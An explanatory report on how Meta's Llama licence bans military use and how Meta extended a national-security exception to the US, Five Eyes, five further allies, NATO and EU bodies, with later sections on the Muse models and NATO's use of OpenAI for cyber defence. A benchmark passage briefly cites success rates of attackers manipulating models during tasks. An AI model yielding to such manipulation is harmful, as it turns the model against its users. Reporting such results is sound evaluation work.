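# Meta's Extension of Llama's National-Security Permission to Allied Governments

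## What did Llama's terms forbid, and how did Meta make an exception?

Llama is a family of large language models (AI systems that read and write text) that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta's terms forbid using the models for military purposes or espionage. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors. A spokesperson said the exception also covered those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership. On 23 September 2025 Meta extended this national-security permission to five more countries in Europe and Asia, to NATO and to European Union institutions.

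Llama has open weights, meaning that Meta publishes the numbers the model acquires in training, which determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy, run it and alter it, usually by fine-tuning (training it further on their own data to fit it to a task). Meta gave the first version only to researchers it approved, but an unauthorised copy was circulating on BitTorrent within about a week. Meta opened the family to commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023. It released Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 during 2024 and Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, then moved on to a successor family, Muse, in 2026. The Deccan Herald reported that downloads had passed 350 million by August 2024.

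Meta calls Llama "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the body that looks after the term, disagrees. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) gives the two main objections: Meta does not disclose its training data, and it restricts what people may do with the models, including by banning military use. Meta describes the models more modestly to developers than to the press. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

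Meta asks for contact details and presents its conditions before a user can download Llama 3.1 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. After the download, the user decides where to run the model and who sees its inputs and outputs. Meta "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless the user shares them with the company or publishes them. Meta also cannot switch off a copy on someone else's server the way an online chatbot's operator can close an account, so it has only its contract with the user to rely on.

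### How a forbidden use becomes a breach of contract

That contract is the Community License, and Meta issues a new one for each version of Llama. Its structure hardly changed between Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), and it works in four steps.

1. A person or organisation accepts the licence, either by clicking a button or simply by using or distributing any part of the model.
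2. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model.
3. The licence makes that use conditional on obeying the law, trade rules included, and on keeping to a second document, the Acceptable Use Policy. The licence incorporates the policy "by reference", a legal device that gives the policy's list of forbidden uses the same force as if Meta had typed it into the licence itself.
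4. If the user breaks any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it.

A use that Llama's terms forbid is a breach of contract even where no law prohibits it. An army that asks Llama to summarise an intelligence report may be acting legally and still be in breach. California law governs the agreement and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction, although a licensee based in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contracts with Meta's Irish subsidiary. The licence gives Meta no right to inspect licensees and does not require them to tell Meta how they use the model. Meta depends largely on other people to detect violations, and the policy ends with an address for reporting them.

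Under Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, the research-only licence for the first version, a breach ended the licence automatically, and changes to the terms were binding only if both sides signed them. From Llama 2 onwards, Meta can choose whether to terminate the licence after a breach, and the licence has no clause on amendments. Meta can therefore create an exception in practice by making it known that it will not enforce a given term. The licence does not settle whether such a statement would bind Meta if it later changed its mind, which is a question of contract law.

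### The military-use clause, version by version

The military-use clause is the first item in the Acceptable Use Policy's section on activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". It covers "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and materials or activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting arms and related know-how.

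| Version | Released | What the terms rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA | February 2023 | Military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance, biometric processing, and any commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage, anything subject to ITAR |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Same wording |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Same wording |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | Same wording, plus anything subject to two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons |
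| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Same wording as Llama 3.2 |

The clause in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* reappears unchanged in Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and in the terms for Llama 3.1. The two statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, first appear in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) dates that release to 25 September 2024, about six weeks before the company announced its exception for US agencies. The additions were therefore not a safeguard introduced with the exception. The same release also limited European companies' use of multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text.

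The reference to ITAR widens the clause considerably. Defence contractors handle controlled technical data in much of their ordinary work, so the clause could apply to a firm that used Llama to index engineering drawings, even if no military or intelligence personnel were involved.

The clause probably covered even harmless office work in a defence ministry, because it treats any use "related to" the listed fields as an instance of the dangerous activity. Press reports in November 2024 also read it as a general ban on military work. A lawyer could argue that harmless work was never banned, because the clause sits under a heading about risk of death or injury.

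Defence users could also fall foul of several other lines in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*:

- **Weapons.** A separate item covers "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". It is unclear whether "illegal" limits the words in the bracket. If it does not, a manufacturer working on a lawful missile would be in breach.
- **Critical infrastructure, transport and heavy machinery.** The policy rules out using Llama to operate any of these. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants help in managing a city's grid, and answers that it may not use Llama for this. Running the power supply of a naval base looks much the same.
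- **Malicious code.** The policy forbids creating malware or doing anything that could interfere with the working of a computer system, which describes most offensive cyber operations.
- **Deception.** It also forbids creating disinformation, impersonating people and generating fake online engagement, all of them familiar tools of military influence campaigns.
- **Removing safety measures.** Since Llama 3.2, users may not circumvent restrictions or safety measures. A military team that fine-tuned a model to stop it refusing questions about explosives would run into this line even if Meta had waived the military-use clause.

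A permission for "national security" work could set aside only the military-use clause or the whole group of prohibitions. Setting aside the whole group would allow much more, and which of the two the permission does depends on its text.

### The announcement of 4 November 2024

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, made the exception public in a post titled *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He said Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting their work. The post named fourteen partner firms, including arms manufacturers and defence-technology companies (Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir), consultancies such as Booz Allen and Deloitte, and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and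 Oracle.

Some of the uses Clegg described had little to do with combat. Oracle was building on Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults and return aircraft to service faster. Lockheed Martin had put the model into its in-house "AI Factory" for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for sensitive data, and IBM was supplying it to national security agencies in data centres the agencies ran themselves. Clegg also described possible future uses for such models, such as tracking terrorist financing or strengthening cyber defences.

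One example was plainly military work that would breach the published policy. Scale AI, a contractor that prepares data and adapts models for government clients, was fine-tuning Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg wrote about this in the present tense, as already under way.

Yet the post does not mention the Acceptable Use Policy. The word "exception" comes from the press. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported the same day that Meta had "granted approval" to agencies and contractors. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024) carried a fuller text of that story, which described the announcement as an exception to the military-use clause. It also reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies or their partners used the technology. The spokesperson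 said, in words close to Clegg's, that the countries concerned were responsible for ethical and lawful use. The Deccan Herald also called the step an exception and a shift in policy.

### The policy stayed as it was

Meta did not write the exception into the terms of Llama 4, which came out five months after the announcement. Llama 4's policy still has the military-use clause in full, with no exemption for governments, contractors or allies. The older policies have no exception either. The Llama 3 policy still has the clause on Meta's developer site, where the menus now also list the Muse models of 2026.

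The closest thing to a written procedure is an entry in the Meta FAQ. Any researcher, academic institution, "government agency, government partner, or other entity" whose intended use the licence or policy currently prohibits can email a detailed request, which Meta will consider "on a case-by-case basis". The entry names no countries and gives no criteria, so on its face an agency of any government could apply.

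Clegg's post reads as a standing grant to a whole class of users, whereas the FAQ describes case-by-case decisions on individual requests. Both may be accurate, if the announcements show whom Meta is prepared to approve and the email address is where those users apply. Alternatively, agencies and contractors covered by the announcements may be relying on them without applying, or the large partners may have private agreements with Meta.

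Meta appears not to have published any text of the permission, such as an amended clause, a standard letter or a list of eligible bodies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it allows weapon development or only lifts the general military ban, whether it extends to a subcontractor three tiers down, which versions of Llama it applies to, or whether Meta can withdraw it. Posts by Meta's executives and remarks by its spokespeople are the best public evidence of its scope, and both are loosely worded.

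### Permission and technical access

The language of those statements can also mislead readers who know only online services, by suggesting that Meta unlocked something. Clegg wrote of making Llama "available". His successor, Kaplan (2025), wrote of "expanding this access" in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, the post that announced the extension to further allies.

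Llama's weights had been publicly available since Llama 2. As Kaplan explained in making the case for Llama, governments can download the model, fine-tune it on their own secret data, host it in classified environments and run it on devices in the field. An engineer at the French defence ministry could have done all of this with the same files the day before the September 2025 announcement. Meyer wrote in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military, who had built a tool on an older Llama model, had done much the same as Meta was then letting US contractors do, "only without its permission".

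The allies thus gained contractual permission. Before, a defence ministry that used Llama broke its agreement with Meta, and Meta could demand that it delete the model and anything built on it that still contained Llama. This may have mattered little to an intelligence service working in secret, since Meta would be unlikely to find out, but it matters more to a company with a public contract and a legal department.

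The policy also restricts intermediaries, because a licensee agrees not to use Llama for a forbidden purpose or to "allow others to use" it for one. On that wording, a cloud provider that knowingly hosted the model for an army would itself be in breach, whatever its customer had agreed to. Most governments obtain software through such firms, which helps to explain why both posts give so much space to naming partner companies and why Clegg's grant covered contractors as well as agencies.

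## Which allied governments were admitted, and what were they allowed to do?

Clegg's post of 4 November 2024 was about the United States and mentioned its "closest allies" without naming them. A Meta spokesperson named them to the press. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, similar agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get Llama. A spokesperson told the New York Times much the same, though the version reprinted in the Deccan Herald does not mention allied contractors. For the next ten months, these remarks seem to have been the firmest public evidence that a British or Australian defence ministry could use Llama.

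Kaplan confirmed in his post of 23 September 2025 that Meta had made Llama available to the four countries "and their private sector partners" since late 2024, and wrote that it was "now expanding this access".

| Date | Beneficiary | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | US agencies and the companies supporting them | Clegg, in a post |
| 4–5 November 2024 | Agencies and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | A spokesperson, in press reports |
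| 23 September 2025 | The same four countries and their "private sector partners" | Kaplan, in a post |
| 23 September 2025 | France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea | Kaplan, in the same post |
| 23 September 2025 | NATO and European Union institutions | Kaplan, in the same post |

### The countries left out

The September list added the remaining members of the G7 group of large democracies. Outside that group, Meta has named only Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. Kaplan called the newcomers "key" democratic allies but gave no criteria for choosing them.

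Israel is the most conspicuous absence. NDTV remarked on it in 2024, and Kaplan did not add the country in 2025. Meta has also named only six of NATO's 32 members: the US, the UK, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. The 26 it has not named include Poland, the Netherlands, Spain, Turkey and all the Nordic and Baltic members.

Whether "NATO" includes them depends on how one reads a short phrase. Engadget's *Meta is making its Llama AI models available to more governments* took it to mean organisations associated with NATO and the EU, while Galvin (2025), in *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama*, listed "NATO, and the European Union". The narrower reading fits the post better, because France, Germany and Italy belong to both bodies, and Kaplan would have had no reason to name them if naming the bodies had already covered every member.

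The term "European Union institutions" is also imprecise. In the EU's treaties it means seven bodies, including the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The European Defence Agency and the border agency Frontex are not among them, although their work is much closer to defence and security than that of most of the seven. Kaplan probably did not have the treaty definition in mind, but Meta has not publicly specified which bodies it meant.

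Kaplan said Meta would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government", wording that Clegg's post did not include. Consulting Washington does not give it a veto, and Kaplan did not say whether Meta had consulted it about the nine allies already admitted. As of December 2026, Meta does not appear to have announced any more.

### What the governments may do with Llama

Kaplan said governments could fine-tune Llama on secret data, host it "at various levels of classification" and run it on devices in the field. Meta (2025) explained in a post about its American military users that a model running on the device itself keeps working with a poor internet connection or none.

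Open weights had already made all of this possible, so the offer is weak evidence of the permission's limits. Kaplan restricted the permission to "defense and national security purposes", but he did not exclude weapons design, target selection, surveillance or any other use within that field. He also did not mention a classification limit, a duty to report to Meta, an expiry date or a particular version of Llama. Like Clegg, he left the countries responsible for using Llama ethically and lawfully.

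The permission matters to armed forces, defence ministries, intelligence services and the companies that work for them. Many other public bodies, such as tax offices and health ministries, never needed it, because they can use Llama under the ordinary terms in any country as long as they follow the Acceptable Use Policy.

It is less certain whether those companies have access in the countries that joined in 2025. Kaplan expressly included private-sector partners when he described the Five Eyes arrangement, but for France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea he wrote only that Meta was expanding "this access". That probably includes their contractors on the same terms, though a company's lawyers might want Meta to confirm it before the company signed a defence contract.

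### The suppliers

Clegg named fourteen partner companies in 2024, and Kaplan named nineteen in 2025. Twelve appear in both posts, counting Accenture as one company. Clegg listed Accenture Federal Services, the arm that serves the US government, while Kaplan listed Accenture itself, which makes sense for a list aimed at foreign customers.

Deloitte and Leidos were on Clegg's list but not on Kaplan's. They may still have been working with Llama, because Clegg's companies were to bring the model to US agencies, while Kaplan's were to bring "Llama-based solutions to these US allies". Kaplan also ended his list with "and others".

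The seven new names are AMD, Ask Sage, C3 AI, Circus, Cyberspatial, EdgeRunner AI and Google Cloud. AMD makes chips, and Google Cloud joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle among the large hosting businesses. EdgeRunner AI has built a Llama-based model that runs offline on ordinary laptops. Circus is apparently the Munich robotics company, which would make it one of the few European firms on the list. The list includes no large defence manufacturer from France, Germany, Italy, Japan or South Korea, so the named suppliers through which these governments can get the model are mainly American.

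### The restriction on multimodal models in the EU

Three of the five countries that Meta added are in the European Union, where a second restriction applies in addition to the military-use clause. Since Llama 3.2, the Acceptable Use Policy has withheld all rights in multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there.

The military-use clause limits what a licensee may do, and Meta can waive it by agreeing not to enforce it. Under the EU restriction, however, the user has no licence at all. A German company that downloads a multimodal Llama model therefore has no contractual right to run it, even for a civilian task such as translation, and a waiver of the military-use clause would not give it one.

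The restriction covers both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick. Microsoft's catalogue page for Azure cloud customers, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists text and images as inputs for both models and repeats the restriction in a licence notice. The restriction applies even if a user wants only the text functions, because its wording covers the model rather than the task.

Older text-only models remain open to Europeans. In ptrdvn's Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a user asked whether the restriction on EU use applied to Llama 3.3 70B. A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the restriction concerns multimodal models and that this model handles only text.

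Falling back on Llama 3.3 means using a less capable model, and the test results on the Microsoft page give some measure of the difference. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Maverick scores 69.8 and Llama 3.3 scores 50.5. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores are 43.4 and 33.3. Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, is level with Llama 3.3 in programming and seven points ahead in science. Llama 3.3 cannot read images, which rules it out for work on satellite pictures or drone footage.

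Meta attributed the restriction to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*. The Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, so this reason is weakest for the users Kaplan was addressing. But Kaplan does not mention the restriction in his post, and Meta has not said publicly that the September announcement lifted it.

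### Four cases under the published wording

Suppose the German defence ministry wants to download Maverick and fine-tune it on aerial photographs. Kaplan named Germany, so the military-use clause presumably does not prevent this. The EU restriction applies to an "individual" or a "company", and a ministry is neither, so on a literal reading the ministry has full rights in the model. The licence supports this reading, because it uses the broader word "entity" when it defines a licensee and when it determines which Meta company is party to the contract.

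A court might still decide that "company" was shorthand for any organisation, since Meta evidently wanted to avoid licensing these models to developers in the EU. Meta's FAQ does not settle this, because it too refers only to "EU based companies and individuals". The same question arises for the European Commission and NATO's headquarters in Brussels, though it would not arise for any of these bodies if they used Llama 3.3.

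A German contractor working for that ministry is in a worse position, because the public terms give companies based in the EU no rights in Llama 4 for any purpose. The contractor may fine-tune Llama 3.3 for the ministry if "this access" includes German contractors. It may also use another firm's finished product that contains Llama 4, because the restriction exempts end users. But neither the licence nor the policy defines an end user, and a contractor that builds its own system on someone else's hosted model looks more like a developer.

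An American parent company would not solve the contractor's problem. According to the Meta FAQ, a company outside the EU keeps its rights even if it has European affiliates, but those affiliates may not help develop or distribute anything with the multimodal models. This restriction may affect some of the suppliers on Kaplan's list. Accenture's parent company is headquartered in Dublin, and Circus is covered if it is the Munich company. Either may have a private agreement with Meta that exempts it.

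An American contractor serving the same ministry has the clearest path. Its principal place of business is outside the EU, so it holds the full licence. Under the FAQ, it may distribute products containing the multimodal models in the EU, and its customers there may use them. Developers in its Munich office may also help develop the product, provided they work for the American company and not for a separate German affiliate. Kaplan's post covers military use, since it describes American suppliers as the means of reaching the allies.

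The licence requires the American firm to obey trade laws, so even with Meta's permission, the firm needs any export licence that Washington may demand. The ministry's position is safe only while it is an end user. If it takes over the weights to fine-tune them on secret data, which Kaplan advertised as one of the attractions, it becomes a developer and the doubt about the word "company" applies again.

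The last case is the defence ministry of a NATO member that Meta did not name, such as Poland or Norway. If "NATO" means the organisation itself, the military-use clause still binds both ministries in full for both Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The EU question also applies to Poland, but not to Norway, which is outside the Union. Either ministry could write to Meta under the case-by-case procedure or wait for Meta to add it to the list.

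Polish and Norwegian officers could presumably use a Llama-based tool that NATO itself ran, for example at an allied headquarters. It is much less clear whether NATO could hand the tool to national forces for use under national command. The policy forbids a licensee to let others use Llama for a prohibited purpose, so both NATO and the receiving ministry might be in breach. Meta has published nothing about shared systems, although sharing them is a large part of what the alliance does.

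### Newer products with different terms

In 2026 Meta lifted its ban on multimodal use in the EU for its API, but not for the Llama models that people had already downloaded. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record of changes to corporate policies, shows that Meta made the change on 9 July, when it renamed the Llama API the Meta Model API. An API lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's servers, so it is of little use to a ministry that must keep its data inside its own classified network. Meta's FAQ still describes the restriction as part of the terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

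A month later Meta released a model that such a ministry could run itself. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, has open weights, handles text and images, and carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the material for any purpose, with no military-use clause, list of approved governments or exclusion for European companies. Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, called the terms "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective", as quoted in Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026).

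The German contractor and the Polish ministry can therefore use Muse Glimmer for defence work without asking Meta. They would not have to accept a weaker model, since Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* gives it 83.5 on GPQA Diamond, well above Maverick's 69.8. The compressed version fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The September 2025 list still matters to organisations that have built their systems on Llama, but a government starting a new system has less reason to care whether it is listed.

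## Why did Meta extend the permission, and what has come of it?

Meta's most practical argument for Llama is that governments can keep secret data on their own systems. When an analyst uses an ordinary online chatbot, the question and any attached documents go to the provider's servers for processing. A defence ministry cannot handle classified material that way unless it trusts the provider's network as much as its own. If the ministry instead downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, the documents stay there. Kaplan said Llama was well suited to national-security work because governments can use it "without the need to transfer sensitive data through third-party AI providers".

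The argument is a sound reason for an army to want an open model, but it applies to every model with open weights, including Chinese ones, so it isn't a reason to choose Llama in particular.

Kaplan's second argument was that America and its closest allies needed "the best tools" for their defence, and that Meta, as an American company, wanted to help. This is his only reason that directly concerns admitting more allies, and it depends on Llama being among the best tools available.

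The third argument is about who sets the world's technical standards. In 2024, Clegg expected that as open models improved and spread, a global standard would emerge, as happened with the Linux and Android operating systems, and become part of manufacturing, finance and commerce everywhere. He thought this would happen with or without the United States, and that China was investing heavily to set the standard first. He therefore argued that it was in the interest of America and other democracies for American open models to become the standard. Kaplan repeated the argument in 2025 without mentioning China, and wrote of "US and allied AI leadership" where Clegg had written mostly about American leadership.

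The comparison with Android is weak. Android is hard to displace because so many apps depend on it, whereas a developer can often replace one language model with another fairly easily, since the same general-purpose software runs most of them. Fine-tuning makes a model harder to replace, because the developer has to repeat it for each new model. A ministry that had fine-tuned Llama on secret data and then put the result through a security review would probably be slow to switch. Defence customers may therefore matter more to Meta's ambition than one would expect from their number.

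### Motives Meta did not state

Meyer, writing in Fortune the day after Clegg's post, thought Meta wanted the US government to use its AI and to officially accept its version of "open source". He counted 13 uses of the phrase in the body of the post. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, which supports many shared software projects, had each recently published a definition of open-source AI that Llama does not meet. If federal agencies adopted Llama as open source anyway, those definitions would matter less.

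Meyer also saw a defensive motive. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, had called for export controls on American AI in response to a report about Chinese military researchers using Llama. Such controls could have threatened Meta's practice of publishing weights for anyone to download. Meyer doubted that Meta could have assembled so many partners in the few days after the report, but he thought the company was partly trying to answer this sort of criticism. Open weights are easier to defend in Congress if the Pentagon's contractors rely on them.

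Public-sector business is a less obvious motive, because Meta gives Llama away. Companies such as Amazon, Oracle and Scale AI earn the money from hosting and adapting the model, although Meta was an investor in Scale AI. Meta has more to sell in hardware. In the post announcing the extension to the new allies, Kaplan also promoted the headsets and other wearable devices that Meta is developing with Anduril for American soldiers. A defence ministry that gets used to receiving free software from Meta might later buy its equipment, though Kaplan did not make that connection.

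Meta may also have wanted better relations with Washington. Kaplan endorsed the administration's AI policy and promised to consult the government before adding countries. But Meta would have written much the same thing if it simply agreed with the policy, so this motive is an inference.

### The timing in US policy

On 22 September 2025, the day before Kaplan's post, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the US federal government, reached an agreement that brought Llama into its OneGov programme. Under OneGov, GSA deals with a supplier once on behalf of every agency. Llama is free, so GSA had no price to negotiate. It instead verified that the model met federal requirements, which spared each agency from negotiating separately with Meta. GSA also echoed Meta's argument about secret data, saying that open models let agencies keep full control over how they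 process and store information.

The arrangement covers all federal departments, civil and military. GSA did not say how many intended to use Llama, so its announcement is evidence of easier access but not of use. German and Japanese ministries have to approve software under their own rules, so GSA's check does not count toward approval there.

GSA and Kaplan tied their announcements to America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. GSA said the Llama arrangement would advance the plan's objectives. Kaplan said the government recognised in the plan that widespread adoption of open models was essential to American and allied leadership, and that Meta endorsed it. The extension to allies therefore fitted the administration's policy closely, though neither announcement shows that Washington asked for it.

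### Who has used Llama for defence?

The largest deployment with a published figure is at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer. The company put Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of company data on Lockheed's own premises, and said that more than 40,000 of its employees in the United States were already using "the capability" (Lockheed Martin, 2024). The number probably counts users of the whole tool, which may contain other models, so it does not measure how much work Llama does. The tool is a contractor's office software, which may help Lockheed develop weapons faster but does not give soldiers access to Llama.

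Meta's own example in September 2025 was smaller. Kaplan said the company was working with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which handles logistics, on a pilot project to show how AI, with augmented and virtual reality, could speed up routine repairs and return equipment to the field sooner. He did not say what part Llama played, how many soldiers were taking part or whether repairs had become faster. He was describing a demonstration, and his company has both an AI model and headsets to promote.

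| Organisation | Work with Llama | Stage when announced | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | In-house tool for processing company data | In use, November 2024 | Defence industry |
| Scale AI | Fine-tuning for planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses | Under way, November 2024 | Military and intelligence |
| Oracle | Condensing aircraft maintenance documents | Under way, November 2024 | Maintenance |
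| Deloitte | Services for agencies and nonprofits in education, energy and small business | Under way, November 2024 | Civil |
| US Army | Faster equipment repairs | Pilot, September 2025 | Military logistics |

Every organisation in the table was working for American users, and neither of Meta's announcements documents an allied deployment. When Kaplan wrote, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had had permission for about ten months. An example from one of them would have been the obvious way to recommend Llama to France or Japan, but he offered only the American repair pilot.

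His silence is weak evidence that the allies were not using Llama. An intelligence service is unlikely to want to appear in a corporate blog post, and Meta might not know that the service was using the model. The announcements show that these governments are allowed to use Llama, but any claim that they do needs evidence from the governments or their suppliers.

### Meta's best models are no longer open

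The new allies gained permission to use a family of models that Meta was about to abandon. Llama 4 was five months old when Kaplan admitted them, and Meta has not released another Llama since. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights, so users could reach it only through a service. A defence ministry attracted by Meta's argument about secret data could not install the model on its own classified network.

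Meta has since returned to open weights for some models, releasing Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open on 15 October. But it has kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

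That policy is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's wish to give allies the best tools. A ministry that needs to run a model inside its own network can get only Meta's second-best models. Meta may have good safety reasons for this, since it cannot recall published weights if someone finds a dangerous use for them. In 2024, though, Clegg presented openness as the way for America to lead and did not suggest the strongest models would be an exception.

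### What the Muse licences allow

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict how or in which countries the material is used, but it sets a few conditions. Anyone who passes the material on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. A licensee who sues, claiming that the material infringes a patent, can lose the patent rights that the licence grants. The licence is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Meta has not publicly given the same assurance for its Llama permission.

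The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the move to a standard licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calling the licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

The model card, which describes Muse Glimmer to developers, refers to a separate "Usage Policy". The card itself excludes only uses that break the law, including trade law, and uses that the Apache licence prohibits. It does not mention military work. The Llama licence made its Acceptable Use Policy part of the contract, but the standard Apache text has no such clause. A policy that Meta mentions on a model card is therefore unlikely to limit the rights of someone who received the model under Apache 2.0, though a careful contractor would still read it before bidding for defence work.

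Muse Spark Open has different terms. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it is releasing the weights under a "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", which let "many developers" use the model for free. Some users will therefore have to pay or reach an agreement with Meta. Chen (2026) reported the release under the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

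The new model's release post does not mention military use, governments or the allies admitted in 2025. A defence ministry would have to check the licence for a clause restricting military use. If it found one, it could not safely rely on Kaplan's announcement, because he wrote only about Llama. Meta would then have to extend its permission to the new model or grant the ministry a separate one.

The licence matters because this is the more powerful of the two open models and could plausibly be used at a secure site. It handles images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens (fragments of words) at once. Meta says it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which together can hold about a terabyte of memory. A headquarters could in principle run it in a locked room without a data centre or an internet connection.

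### Is the American standard winning?

Meta's results against Chinese models are closer than its rhetoric about leadership suggests. In the Muse Glimmer model card, Meta tests the model against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Excluding two safety tests, Muse Glimmer scores higher on 12 of the 22 benchmarks and Qwen on 10.

Many of the gaps are too small to matter to a user, and the larger ones don't all favour the same model. Muse Glimmer leads by 75.5 to 62.5 on MCP Atlas, which tests how well a model uses outside software tools. Qwen leads by 75.6 to 65.9 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a computer, and by 60.7 to 51.7 on TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line. Muse Glimmer does better on both safety tests. In one, attackers try to manipulate a model while it carries out tasks, and they succeed 28.4% of the time against Muse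 Glimmer and 40.3% against Qwen. That difference might matter more to a defence buyer than a few points in programming.

Muse Spark Open competes with larger Chinese models. Meta said it rivalled and in some cases outperformed similar products from leading Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). But in its title for the release, Meta claims only that it is the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

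Lambert (2026) gave a less flattering outside assessment in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. He judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin but still behind the best Chinese ones, some of which had been out for months. He estimated that the week's releases had roughly halved the gap between the two countries. Without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, he wrote, Chinese companies would have had more than 20 open models better than the best Western one.

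By that account, the outcome Clegg warned about came close to happening in the two years after his post. The national-security permission did little to prevent it, though it would be unfair to blame the permission, since allowing military use does not make a model better. Developers choose open models mainly for their quality and terms, and for much of 2025 and 2026 Meta had no new open model to offer.

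Meta's view of foreign users has also changed. Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes adoption abroad, although he wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States. This approach is more consistent with pursuing a worldwide standard than a list of approved governments is, because every new user, even a rival, strengthens a standard.

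### NATO turned to OpenAI for cyber defence

OpenAI published figures on NATO's use of AI in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* on 17 November 2026, fourteen months after Kaplan extended the permission to NATO. The company says it works with the NATO Communications and Information Agency to give NATO's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. The work is part of a programme called Daybreak, in which approved defenders use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm vulnerabilities and test repairs.

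OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That would average about 115,000 tokens a second, far more than staff could produce by typing questions into a chatbot, which suggests that automated systems are working through large amounts of code. But the figure is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) noted that the company did not specify the period it covers. The total also includes everything the models read, and an automated system may read the same file many times.

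*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that software maintainers confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged issues they assessed. That rate is high for automated bug-hunting, which often produces false alarms, but it excludes issues the maintainers had not yet examined.

Military staff have also practised with OpenAI's tools. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reported that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn included OpenAI Daybreak and AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, in its Crossed Swords exercise in November 2026. The exercise trains people in offensive cyber operations alongside conventional ones. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help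 in an exercise that month. Llama would have been awkward to use for this kind of training even with Meta's permission, because its policy separately forbids creating malicious code.

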